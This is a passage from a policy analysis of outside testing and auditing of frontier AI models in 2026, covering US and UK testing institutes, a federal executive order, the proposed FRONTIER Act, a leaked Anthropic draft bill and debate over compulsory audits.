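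According to the accord, turning the four steps into law may make sense over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### What government institutes can demand

CAISI, the American testing centre, tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, specialists from across the government may take part. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers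 frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which is better access than many private evaluators get. But a bad result leads only to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

An executive order in June added a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). A draft proposed giving the government 90 days to review models before release, but the signed order allowed 30 after industry pushback, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Thirty days would still be longer than any testing period in the earlier table of pre-release tests.

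The White House's framework for evaluating AI models is voluntary, and its rules aren't public. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A company can't prepare for a test whose standards only its larger rivals have seen. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of cyberattack tests would help developers train for them. But the government could publish who runs the tests, how long they last and what happens afterwards without revealing the questions.

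UK AISI has more money than CAISI and publishes more, but like CAISI, it has no legal right to access companies' models. A parliamentary committee listed that as a gap in November. Both institutes therefore depend on companies' cooperation, but the European Commission can compel it.

### Two proposals for Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would introduce two kinds of outside check. One, which resembles the Illinois audit, would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Every year, an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

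Under the other, more ambitious check, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the framework was adequate and the company's safeguards worked well enough. Its review would include models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not quietly negotiate changes first. It could request unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and would have to disclose any material limits on what it saw.

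If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend work on the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing and appeal to a court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

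Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A company just above the $5 billion threshold has revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, so a violation lasting a year could cost it a fifth of its annual revenue. The same fine would be less than a thousandth of annual revenue for Google's parent, Alphabet, which takes in roughly $400 billion a year. The largest companies would probably worry more about a suspension.

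The bill also defines an incident more broadly than California does. Any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would count, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. But the bill would bar states from imposing new duties in this area, and the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the first federal compliance audits would be due in January 2028, when Illinois's audits begin. The licensed verifiers would start later, because officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and companies would have a further year after the first suitable licence was issued.

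Anthropic's proposal was a confidential draft until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Not requiring a licence would let new evaluators start sooner, but it would remove the threat of losing one for careless work. Having to go to court first would slow the government down in an emergency, but it would also make it harder for officials to suspend a company's model for political reasons. That is a serious concern when the White House has been drawing the testing centre closer to itself.

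Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action as of early September. At the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus on AI legislation was elusive, and Trump opposed a federal law. Anthropic said that the part of its draft overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

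### Whose expertise the rules require

None of these rules requires a developer to involve the public in testing, though the European Code comes closest. The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, so a team testing for biological weapons needs people who know biology. When companies gather background information on risks, they may use surveys and community consultations, including to study effects on vulnerable groups, but the Code also lets them use other methods and consult nobody.

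The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to have access to specialists in the safety of frontier models, and would let verifiers subcontract work to experts. Panels on specific catastrophic risks could advise on licences. The public could report incidents, but officials would be required to read only those reports that come from developers. The public could also comment on draft regulations, as with most federal rules.

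The bill defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that a verifier could meet all its requirements without many kinds of expertise. The verifier would not have to hire a psychiatrist, for example, or test a model in Tamil. The definition covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves weapons, certain autonomous crimes or a model that escapes control. If a chatbot reinforced the delusions of 500 people in separate conversations, that would not be such an incident, however many of them were harmed.

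### Should outside audits be compulsory?

The best argument for legally requiring companies to cooperate with outside evaluators is that they can otherwise withdraw when their cooperation matters most. Participants in METR's spring assessment could leave without anyone finding out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that denied its verifier access would face daily fines. A legal requirement would also cover developers that never volunteered, about which the public currently knows least.

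Critics reply that an audit can become a form-filling exercise. This is a strong objection to audits of the Illinois type, for the reason given above, and New York City's law on hiring tools shows that the problem occurs in practice. The objection applies less to a verifier who must judge whether safeguards are adequate, but that verifier has a harder task. The bill defines adequate safeguards as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. METR's estimate of how much research at Anthropic had sped up remained very uncertain, even though that question is much narrower.

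King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, thinks the bill avoids locking immature science into law because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into the statute. Verifiers could change their methods as models change. But officials would still have to set minimum requirements for assessments, within 180 days, and a verifier whose methods went beyond those requirements might lose clients to a cheaper one.

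Fathom, a group that supports the bill, wants a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could improve their methods and lower their prices, but it could also reward leniency, as it did among the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The bill partly addresses this by allowing a verifier's licence to be revoked if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair. That would discourage leniency, but it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. Letting an outside body assign the verifier would address leniency more directly.

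Industry critics also object to the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier bill. The companies that the FRONTIER Act covers should be able to afford the audit itself, since a $1 million audit would be about 0.3% of the smallest company's yearly AI spending. If lawmakers later lowered the thresholds, the same fee could hurt a start-up while barely affecting Google, and large companies might then welcome the rule as protection from competitors.

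These American audits would not delay most releases either, since none requires an outsider's approval before launch. But a model can therefore reach the public, or be used inside the company for months, before the next report is due. Apollo Research has been testing new OpenAI models so often that a verifier who reported twice a year could be three models behind.

The risk of false assurance is harder to dismiss, because a legal requirement makes a weak audit look official. Customers may read "passed its federal audit" as "safe", even if the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own rules. Desai suggests that reports should state their scope and limits clearly. Legislators could also begin with the parts that depend least on unsettled science: a right of access, a ban on the worst conflicts of interest, and a duty to publish what the auditor found and what it could not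 examine. They could wait to set a legal pass mark until two competent teams examining the same company usually reached the same answer.
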